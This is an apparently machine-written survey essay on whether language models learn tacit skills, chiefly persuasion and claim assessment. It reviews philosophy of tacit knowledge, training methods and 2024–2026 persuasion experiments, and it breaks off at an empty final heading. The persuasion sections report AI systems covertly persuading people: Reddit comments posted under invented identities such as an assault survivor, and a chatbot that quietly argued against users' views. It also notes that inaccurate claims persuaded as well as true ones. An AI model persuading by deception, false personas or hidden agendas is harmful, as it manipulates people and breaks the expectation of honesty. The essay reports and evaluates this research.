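# Whether language models acquire tacit skills such as judgement, persuasion and claim assessment

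## Tacit skill and how a language model might acquire it

Tacit skill is the ability to do a task reliably without being able to fully state the rules behind it. Speaking one's native language and riding a bicycle are everyday examples. Much professional judgement is also tacit. An experienced advocate notices when a jury has stopped listening, and an experienced scientist drops some ideas at once, but neither could write down a procedure that would let a beginner do as well. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, much of it written by people with such skills. Researchers disagree about whether the models pick up the skills as well as the wording. The question matters most for persuasion, claim assessment (judging whether a statement is true, likely or worth taking seriously) and the choice of research projects, because nobody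 has a full set of rules for these tasks that could be programmed.

The researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first describe how they did this, but structured interviews about particular incidents brought out a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so reasoning from adult medicine would have misled a nurse. Crandall and another colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and wrote a training programme for newcomers. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein retell the case in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), where they try to work out when such intuitions deserve trust.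 Articulation means stating a skill in words accurately enough that the statement matches what actually drives the behaviour. The nurses had the skill but lacked its articulation, which the interviews partly supplied.

### Knowing how and being able to say how

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how they do it. Polanyi argued that even a witness who builds a likeness with a police Identikit, by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline, must match each feature against the remembered face and cannot explain how. He described tacit knowing as relying on particulars while attending to the whole, so a pianist who shifts attention to the fingers begins to falter (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, *Where Polanyi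 Meets Galois*, 2026). He also held that an art which nobody can specify in detail passes from master to apprentice by example. Training a neural network on examples is more like that apprenticeship than like programming.

In a 1945 lecture to the Aristotelian Society, Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction between knowing *that* a proposition is true, such as that London is in the United Kingdom, and knowing *how* to do something, such as swim or argue well. He rejected the view that every ability rests on propositions the person consults before acting. Consulting the right proposition at the right moment, he argued, is itself something a person can do well or badly, so it would need a further proposition to guide it, and so on without end. At some point people must be able to act without consulting a proposition. A complete rulebook for judgement is therefore hard to imagine even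 in principle, since somebody has to judge when each rule applies.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it stays unspoken, which neither Polanyi nor Ryle had done. People could put *relational* tacit knowledge into words if someone made the effort, but they keep it secret or have never had occasion to spell it out. The cues that the interviewers drew from the nurses are of this kind. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. A cyclist cannot explain how to balance, but scientists could in principle work it out, and a machine could reproduce the performance. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a living language do, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Collins saw no foreseeable way of making it explicit.

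Persuasion probably draws on all three kinds of tacit knowledge. A fundraiser may have a well-tried opening line that she has never mentioned to anyone (relational), a voice that she controls without thinking (somatic), and a sense of what her audience would currently find presumptuous (collective). A text-based model does not need the voice. It might well learn opening lines from thousands of documents, but it is contested whether it can acquire the sense of what an audience would find presumptuous.

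### When intuition deserves trust

Polanyi and Ryle show that skill can involve more than its stated rules, but they do not help anyone tell real skill from a confident guess. Kahneman and Klein are more useful for that. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and were often right. The two expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

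Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, which drew on his studies of chess masters. The situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight. Kahneman and Klein derive two conditions for skilled intuition from this definition. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between identifiable cues and what happens next. The person must also have had a proper chance to learn those relationships through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

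A regular environment may still contain a lot of chance. Poker is regular because good bets pay off over many hands, even though any one of them may lose. Individual share prices are not regular, because any public cue that predicted a price would already be reflected in it. Long-range political forecasting doesn't count as regular either, and Philip Tetlock's highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Some environments are worse than irregular because their feedback teaches people something false. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these environments "wicked". His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted and received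 quick, clear feedback that his hunches were right.

These two conditions, and the ways Kahneman and Klein saw experts fail, lead to five questions to ask about any claim that a person or a model has a tacit skill.

1. Was there a regularity to learn? If no cue available at the time bears on the outcome, apparent success is luck.
2. Was there feedback to learn it from? The feedback has to concern the skill in question. A physician who hears that a patient was satisfied has learned little about whether the diagnosis was right.
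3. Does the skill hold on new instances? Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, recalls an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because every horse picture in its collection carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test did not expose the trick.
4. Can the skill be stated? Skilled judges are often unaware of the cues that guide them, so an expert's own explanation is a hypothesis about the skill and needs testing like any other.
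5. Can anyone check it? The checker needs a ground truth, an independent answer against which to score the judgement. The nurses had the blood test. For a hard-to-verify task, one for which no quick, agreed test shows whether the result is good, there may be only the opinion of other experts.

The last question matters because asking judges how sure they are does not show whether they are right. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that separates sound intuitions from unsound ones. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. Expertise is also uneven, which makes the third question harder to answer. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting signs of fraud, and neither they nor their clients can easily tell where their expertise ends.

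People need fairly strong regularities to develop intuition, but statistical procedures can exploit weak ones because they detect faint cues and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgement and mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in the remaining 65. A language model might therefore still learn something in a field where human experts never develop real intuition.

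### Three routes into a model

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. Everything it can do comes from procedures that change those weights, and three of these procedures could plausibly teach it a tacit skill.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word the writer actually used. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that word, which is 1.61 at 20 per cent and 0.92 at 40 per cent. The procedure repeats these steps across a very large collection of writing.

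Language models are trained to predict the next word, and that word often depends on somebody's judgement. A referee's report on a flawed paper names the flaw, so a model that gives high probability to the right criticism must have learned something about what referees notice. Similarly, the transcript of a negotiation goes differently after a clumsy opening than after a skilful one. When a cue and its consequence both appear in the text, a model can in principle learn the link even if nobody states it.

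Pretraining is close to ideal as a source of rapid and unequivocal feedback, because the network gets an unambiguous correction at every word. But the correction is based on what people wrote, whether or not they were right. A network that perfectly predicts the notes of a poor clinician scores just as well as one that perfectly predicts the notes of a good clinician. It may learn to distinguish the two, since that helps with prediction, but pretraining doesn't reward it for following the better one. Text is also an incomplete record of skill. If the nurses wrote "doctor called, infection suspected" and left out what they had seen, the notes contain the judgement but not the cue that led to it. Collins and Thorne raise a version of this objection about the spoken discussions in which scientists form their views of one another's work.

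Post-training covers the later stages that shape a pretrained model's behaviour with examples, ratings or rewards. In its best-known form, people read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then build a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers so that the preferred one gets the higher score. A common formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

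P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer A is about 73 per cent. If the rater chooses B, training adjusts the reward model to narrow or reverse the gap between the scores. Once the reward model predicts raters' choices reasonably well, it replaces the raters. It scores the language model's answers, and the language model is then trained to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

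Training on human ratings suits tacit skill in one respect, because raters never have to give their reasons. An editor who knows good prose on sight can train a model without a theory of prose. Raters may even be able to reward work that they could not produce. Kahneman and Klein mention that second-rank chess players could see the merit of a move by Fischer or Kasparov once someone had explained it, though they would not have found it themselves. An older result suggests that a model of a judge can also be more accurate than the judge. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic, using personality-test profiles from a set of 861 patients. He fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's judgements and ran the formulas on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because they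 applied each clinician's judgement more consistently than the clinician did.

Averaging ratings removes inconsistency but does not correct errors that the raters share. Human ratings measure approval, which differs from quality where people are easily impressed. Kahneman and Klein warn that people tend to be overconfident in judgements based on thin but consistent evidence, and that listeners then believe those judgements more than they should. If raters, as listeners, reward confidence, the reward model will learn to score it highly and the language model will learn to produce it. The feedback would then be as prompt and misleading as the typhoid doctor's. The risk is greatest in claim assessment, where an answer can sound right but be wrong without a rater noticing. In persuasion, approval is closer to quality because the audience's reaction is part of the skill.

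The remaining route is to reward measured outcomes instead of opinions. The model makes an attempt, a test scores the result, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. The clearest cases are in games and formal mathematics. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, learned from expert games and from playing against itself, and the rules determined who won. AlphaProof, a later system, learned by trying to prove about 80 million statements in Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof is valid. Chuma and colleagues point out that neither system relies on rules of thumb that a person could write down. The systems' estimates of which moves or proof steps are promising are encoded in learned weights, without stated reasons. Two of the four authors work for a company that sells a type of memory promoted in their paper, but this observation does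 not depend on the product. The two systems are very clear examples of machine tacit skill, because they perform well against a strict ground truth without stated rules.

Reinforcement on outcomes is the only one of these routes that ties learning directly to whether the judgement was right. It requires a test that produces results often enough to learn from. A game of Go ends within hours, but the results of a research programme may take ten years and reflect funding and luck as well as judgement. Even a fast test usually gives a single result for a long chain of choices, without showing which of them contributed to it. Where no direct test exists, developers can substitute a measurable proxy, such as donations received or citations gathered, and a model will then learn whatever raises the proxy.

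Developers often combine these routes in one model, which makes it harder to trace a particular ability to its source. A model that argues well may have learned to argue by training on text, or it may have learned what raters like to read, and its weaknesses would likely differ between the two cases.

### Can a network hold tacit knowledge at all?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that a network only behaves as if it had learned something. The philosopher Martin Davies took up this problem in 1990, and Budding has revived his account for language models. Davies looked for a middle position between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A traditional expert system has explicit knowledge: it stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and retrieves it when asked. Conformity requires only that behaviour fit the rule, so a network can conform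 to several rules at once. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs conforms to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", as long as the two features always appear together in the pictures. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised the same difficulty about grammar. He asked on what grounds anyone could pick out one set of rules as the one that guides speakers, if many sets fit what they say and they represent none of them explicitly.

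Davies's answer was to look at causes inside the system. He set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule.

*Semantic description* requires that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. Words pass easily.

The main condition, *causal systematicity*, is that when several inputs and outputs share a pattern in meaning, a single component inside the system is responsible for all of them. For example, a small network might answer "Paris" to many differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower. It is causally systematic with respect to that fact if one internal mechanism produces all of those answers. If it has stored each prompt and answer separately, it has only memorised a list. An experimenter can tell the two kinds of network apart by intervening on their internals, even if they behave identically on familiar prompts. Altering a shared mechanism changes all the answers about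 the tower together, while altering one entry in a list changes only one answer. Such interventions also offer a reply to Quine, because they can favour one of two rules that fit the behaviour equally well.

*Syntactic structure* is the property that all inputs with a common meaning must share to trigger the same mechanism. Davies used "syntactic" to refer to physical properties of the input representation, not grammar.

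Davies thought that neural networks fail this last condition. In a network with distributed representation, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern shifts with context. "Coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Because the coffee inputs don't all share a property, nothing guarantees that they engage the same mechanism, so the network also lacks causal systematicity.

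Budding replies that the argument doesn't need an identical property. Language models convert words into vectors, or lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. She proposes the weaker condition that inputs with similar meanings must be close enough together in this space for the network to process them by the same route. She attributes this closeness mainly to the embedding layer, which performs the first conversion. That layer can hardly be wholly responsible, because in a standard model it gives a word the same starting vector wherever the word occurs, and only later layers take account of context. Two paraphrases with few words in common therefore have to be brought together in those later layers. This is compatible with her condition, but showing that the condition holds requires evidence about the rest of the processing, because nearness in the first layer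 is not enough.

The capital of France illustrates the argument. The prompt and the answer "Paris" have meanings, so semantic description holds. For causal systematicity, Budding relies on experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They first corrupted the network's internal activity until it answered a factual prompt wrongly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then changed the association stored in one such module, for instance so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new location carried over to paraphrases of the edited prompt, while answers about unrelated subjects mostly stayed the same. If the module were one entry in a list, only the answer to the edited prompt should have changed. Budding reports that an edit making Paris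 the capital of Germany also spread to other wordings of the same fact. She takes this as evidence that the wordings share a mechanism, and hence that the model meets the weakened syntactic condition as well.

Two of the three conditions therefore rest on one family of experiments, and Budding acknowledges its limits. The edits sometimes failed to spread and sometimes disturbed unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that edits elsewhere in the network succeeded about as well as edits where the tracing had located the fact. This weakens the inference that a module stores a fact because changing the module changes the answer, and Budding allows that the mechanism may extend over several layers. Her evidence comes from a single old model, and she calls it preliminary, which seems right. Even so, it refutes Davies's claim that the design of networks rules out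 tacit knowledge.

The Paris experiment settles much less about skills such as persuasion. Knowledge of the capital of France is tacit in Davies's sense only because an engineer cannot read it off the weights. The model can output it in one short sentence, so this is not a case of knowing more than one can tell. Persuasion is such a case, and it lacks the features that made the experiment possible. A prompt about a capital has one right answer, and anyone can list the paraphrases that ought to change along with it. No one has such a list for "find the consideration that will move this listener", where the right output differs from listener to listener and two good persuaders might choose opposite tactics. Without agreement on which cases belong together, an experimenter cannot say which ones a shared mechanism should cover.

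Davies's conditions also do not require the knowledge to be accurate. Budding notes that a network might learn from repeated stereotypes that being male is one of the marks of a doctor. That false rule could meet all three conditions if a shared mechanism used it to produce every relevant answer. To show that a model has a tacit skill at persuasion, a researcher would first have to show that it persuades people on topics and audiences it has not encountered before. The researcher could then use Davies's test to check whether these successes have a common internal cause. This would require an edit to the model that weakened its persuasion across many subjects but left its understanding of those subjects intact.

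## Language models against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Persuasion is easier to score than most kinds of judgement because researchers can ask listeners for their opinion before and after a conversation, and use the change as a ground truth for comparing persuaders. In the first comparisons, language models and people were about equally persuasive.

In April 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how persuasive short written arguments were on 56 claims about issues where few people have fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Members of the public and several models wrote arguments of about 250 words, and readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument about it. The human arguments changed readers' ratings most, but the difference from Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model at the time, was not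 statistically significant. The test was fairly easy for the models, because the human writers were not experts in persuasion and readers could not reply.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead held live debates, pairing 900 people in the United States with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, according to PCtipp's *KIs sind deutlich überzeugender als Menschen*. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters when it received personal details about its opponent, such as age, education and political orientation. Without those details, it did about as well as the humans. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies in 2025 and also found no significant difference between models and people, as Linch notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an article for the research group Forethought.

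### The 2026 contest

The clearest evidence that models persuade better than experts comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which compared models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They registered the plan for each experiment before collecting data so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

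The first three experiments measured opinions. Each listener, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, answered three questions about one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was used as their starting attitude. Software then randomly assigned the listener to a human persuader, a model or a control conversation. The two sides typed to each other for up to ten turns, which usually took about 14 minutes, and the listener then answered the same questions again. Nobody told listeners whether their partner was a person.

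Listeners in the control group chatted with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, about a neutral subject. The study needed this group because people's answers can shift when they are asked the same question twice, even if no one has argued with them. Hackenburg and colleagues defined a persuader's effect as the difference in final attitudes between listeners who talked with the persuader and control listeners, after adjusting for starting attitude, the issue and the number of conversations the listener had already had. An effect of 5 points means that the persuader's listeners ended 5 points closer to the persuader's side than comparable control listeners.

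The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers did not train them for the contest, although developers can train a model directly on persuasion outcomes. They only told the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. They put much more effort into the human side, as the table shows.

| Persuaders | Who they were | Pay and preparation | Effect over control (points) | Models' lead (points) |
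|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 Prolific workers | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8 extra per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £8.50 extra per conversation; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
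| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with 10,000 conversations behind them | £140 an hour; the same prizes; the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, so they could choose the ones they could argue best. The models moved listeners by about 13 points and beat every group of human persuaders. Their narrowest lead was over the debaters, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points.

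The models also led on all ten issues, and their lead was statistically significant in 46 of 49 groups of listeners defined by demographics, politics and psychology. In the first two experiments, the best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the models' average. The models' lead was smaller among listeners who already leaned towards the persuader's position (3.7 points, against 8.7 among those who leaned away from it), perhaps because they had less room to move. It was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. These results are good evidence that the skill holds on new instances, at least for British policy questions in typed conversation.

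The human scores are harder to interpret. World-class debaters scored only about one point higher than the selected laypeople, and the canvassers scored slightly below both. Individuals within a class barely differed in true effectiveness, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.7 points pooled across the classes. If some people were much better than others at persuading a stranger in a 14-minute text chat, the spread would probably be wider.

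Kahneman and Klein's condition about feedback offers one explanation. Competitive debaters learn from adjudicators, and canvassers learn from people they meet face to face. Neither group had spent years learning what persuades Prolific workers reading on a screen. Each debater held about five practice conversations before the first experiment, but nobody told them how much their listeners' views had changed. Both groups may have been experts in a related skill, like the auditors who know accounts receivable but miss fraud.

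### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

If the models' advantage were a tacit skill, people might learn part of it through something like an apprenticeship, just as people have improved at board games by studying programs that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this with 43 of the debaters, who returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could use the tool to argue with the model, read the instructions it had been following, and review old conversations marked with how far each had moved the listener. They could also see what the model would have said at any point in those conversations.

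The debaters' messages grew 19 per cent longer, and they made 1.6 more checkable factual claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent. But their persuasiveness rose by only about 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so they may not have become more persuasive.

The models' lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with the models in the same experiment, whereas the 4.6 in the table uses the models' average across three experiments.) The debaters' gain accounts for only about half of this drop, so the models probably also did slightly worse in the second experiment.

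The researchers then handicapped the models. In the first experiment, debaters had written replies of 54 words on average and taken about 95 seconds over each. The models had written 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, some listeners therefore met a constrained model, whose replies arrived after about 92 seconds and had to match the debaters' average length. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target each day:

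next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample collected. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its target for the remaining messages would be (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 48 words. The constrained models finished with an average of 55 words.

Under these conditions, the models' lead over coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained ones in the same experiment.

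These two results make it hard to call the lead itself a tacit skill. Anyone who read the model's instructions and replies could state the method, which was to supply a lot of relevant information quickly. The debaters noticed this and moved slightly towards it, but nobody can type 294 words in a second. Their main limitation was carrying out the method, not knowing it. The contest rules widened the difference. The software blocked copying and pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down, and a debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might have come closer to the models' output.

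The tie is better evidence of tacit skill than the lead. At human speed and length, the models matched elite debaters who had chosen the issues, done about 16 hours of paid research and practised against a model. A persuader with only 50 words has to decide which point to make to a particular listener at that moment, and nobody has written complete rules for doing so. However, the tie does not isolate judgement, because a model can draw on far more facts than a debater can remember. The models may have matched the debaters by having better material to choose from, even if they chose less well.

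### Whether more claims explain the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to claim density, their term for the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. An automated system extracted the claims from each message and checked them by searching the web. Unconstrained models made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for constrained models.

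The researchers drew two predictions from this account. If the models persuade through information, slowing and shortening their replies should lower listeners' ratings of the content more than their ratings of the partner's manner. Ratings of argument strength and of how much the listener had learned did fall further, by about 11.8 points each on a 100-point scale, compared with 6 to 7 points for feeling understood and for enjoyment.

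They also predicted that persuaders who make more claims would have larger effects, whether or not they are human. They plotted the average effect against the logarithm of the average number of claims for 13 conditions, which covered the different human classes and models. A straight line accounted for 89 per cent of the variation among the 13 average effects (R² = 0.89). The relationship was about as strong among the human conditions alone and among the model conditions alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and models was indistinguishable from zero. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

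This pattern is strong, but it does not establish the cause. The number of claims was not randomly assigned, and the conditions with the most claims also had the longest messages and the fastest replies. Any of these features could have contributed to the persuasion. The pattern also rests on only thirteen averages, which can line up even when, within a single condition, conversations with more claims are no more persuasive than conversations with fewer. The handicap was randomly assigned, but it changed length, delay and number of claims all at once, so it shows that at least one of them matters but not which.

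The tie with the coached debaters is also hard to explain by claim density. The debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation after coaching, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The constrained models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. An increase from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points, and the step from 4.6 to 12 is nearly as large on a logarithmic scale, so it should have added more than 3 points. Either the debaters had some compensating strength, or speed and length matter in their own right. Similarly, one of the researchers' own estimates, which includes the constrained models, found people 1.4 points more persuasive than models at equal numbers of claims, though the confidence interval just reaches zero. An experiment could separate these possibilities by fixing length and delay and randomly assigning models to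 make few or many claims.

Even if claims are the cause, Hackenburg and colleagues do not establish how they persuade. Each claim might make the case a little more persuasive, a long list might look like a strong case, or a persuader who makes many claims might be more likely to hit on the one this listener cares about. In the last case, the models would need very little insight into the listener, because they could try many arguments without knowing which was the right one.

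The human conversations showed little sign that subtler skills persuade better than facts. In 71 per cent of them, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points.

Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' reactions are therefore good feedback for learning to persuade but almost useless for learning to tell the truth.

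### Donations and durability

The fourth experiment asked listeners for money, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments. Dense information had worked less well for prompting political action than for changing opinions, so the researchers told the model to focus on what an individual donation achieves. After the conversation, each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

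Listeners who had talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more of their £1 bonus than the control group, and listeners who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The model's effect was therefore 14.7 pence larger, or about 3.2 times the canvassers' effect, though the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. More of the model's listeners gave something (by 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave were more generous (by 12.9 pence).

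Gifts in the experiment were a fraction of a pound, while AppcoUK's canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Linch objects that such small gifts may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. Listeners were also giving away money they had just received, and the canvassers, who normally meet donors in person, were typing to them. The experiment does show that the models can affect what people do as well as how they answer surveys. But it did not include a model constrained to human speed, so nobody knows whether the models would still outperform canvassers at that speed.

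The effects on opinion faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 listeners answered the policy questions again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models kept a lead of 1.5 points. In the donation study, about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the model or the canvassers when people made a new decision about another £1.

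The effects had looked more durable in earlier studies with shorter follow-ups. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand of Cornell University reported that about half the effect of talking to a chatbot remained after one month in Britain, and a third in the United States. The later figures suggest that most of the effect left after a month will be gone within a year. The small remainder is still some evidence that listeners changed their minds, because someone who only wanted to please the researchers would have little reason to give a shifted answer ten months later.

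### The dispute over the world outside the laboratory

Several writers accept the results of the contest but doubt that they reflect how persuasion normally happens. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include relationship-building, mass messaging and deception, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rank, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI influence is visible outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experimental setting "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have signed up to listen, will read long paragraphs and have no particular reason to distrust the writer.

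Tadepalli looks for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans did about 90 per cent of that spending. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion in conversation, because an advertisement doesn't answer objections as a chatbot does, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The advertisements could have helped Republicans a little while something else hurt them more.

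His point about covert foreign campaigns has similar limits. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. The operators often used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Accounts without readers can't be used to measure how well a model persuades people, although they show that good text is not enough to attract readers.

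Text-message canvassing is closer to laboratory conditions. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, said it had sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people, or 1.7 per cent, had a conversation with its chatbot. Marty Santalucia of the firm Vector Political said that 10 to 20 per cent of people who reply to such texts stay for an hour or more. Tadepalli mistakenly applies this general figure to the people who talked with Parsi's chatbot.

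Santalucia's numbers for his own firm are no more impressive. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) gives a reply rate of 5 to 10 per cent in its account of his work. But he told CBS News that more than 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations, or a little over 1 per cent. The rates may differ because most replies go no further than a word or two.

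If each of Parsi's 400 conversations moved a voter by 12.9 points, as in the laboratory, the average effect across all 23,000 people who received a text would be about 0.2 points, because so few people replied. But the response rate is a poor measure of the model's skill. A Republican strategist told KERA News that a person writes and sends the first message in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only when somebody answers. None of these campaign figures measures whether the people who did talk to a chatbot changed their minds.

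Language models appear to be modestly cheaper than existing methods of persuasion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a language model costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. The language model figure includes the cost of reaching people, since a chatbot is cheap to run but campaigns must still find voters willing to talk to it.

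Stronger evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

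Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, since a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. The result also clearly shows that chatbots can persuade people who do sit through one. But it does not fully separate opportunity from skill, because the hidden chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise and also had to argue without seeming to, which may be harder than open debate.

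The main evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that probably should not have taken place. For several months, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-generated comments, without telling users, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes how they used one model to infer a poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and gave these details to the models that wrote the replies. Some replies were written under false identities, such as a survivor of sexual assault or a trauma counsellor. The researchers said a university ethics committee had approved the work. The forum's moderators complained to the university when they learned of it in 2025, and Reddit banned the accounts and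 said it would make formal legal demands.

Linch reports that the accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds. In an earlier OpenAI test on similar material, paid raters put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. Linch considers the Reddit result more realistic because the accounts lied, and people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. Laboratory tests with honest models might therefore understate how persuasive a model can be.

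The percentiles are not a clean comparison of skill in argument, because the replies also drew on inferred personal details and invented life stories, and nobody can tell how much of the success came from argument. The results come from a draft paper, and the moderators asked the researchers not to publish. The posters did not know they were in an experiment, which removes one objection to the laboratory studies, but they had come to the forum to ask strangers to change their minds, so they may have been more open to persuasion than most people.

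The Reddit result is therefore easier to reconcile with Kalla's than it first appears. In both, the models did well with people who had agreed to hear an argument. None of these studies tested whether a model can persuade a reluctant person to listen. Canvassers have to do this at every door, and much of their tacit skill may lie in it. The 2026 contest did not require this of the canvassers, because it gave them listeners who were already at their keyboards.

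## What persuasive models have learned about persuading

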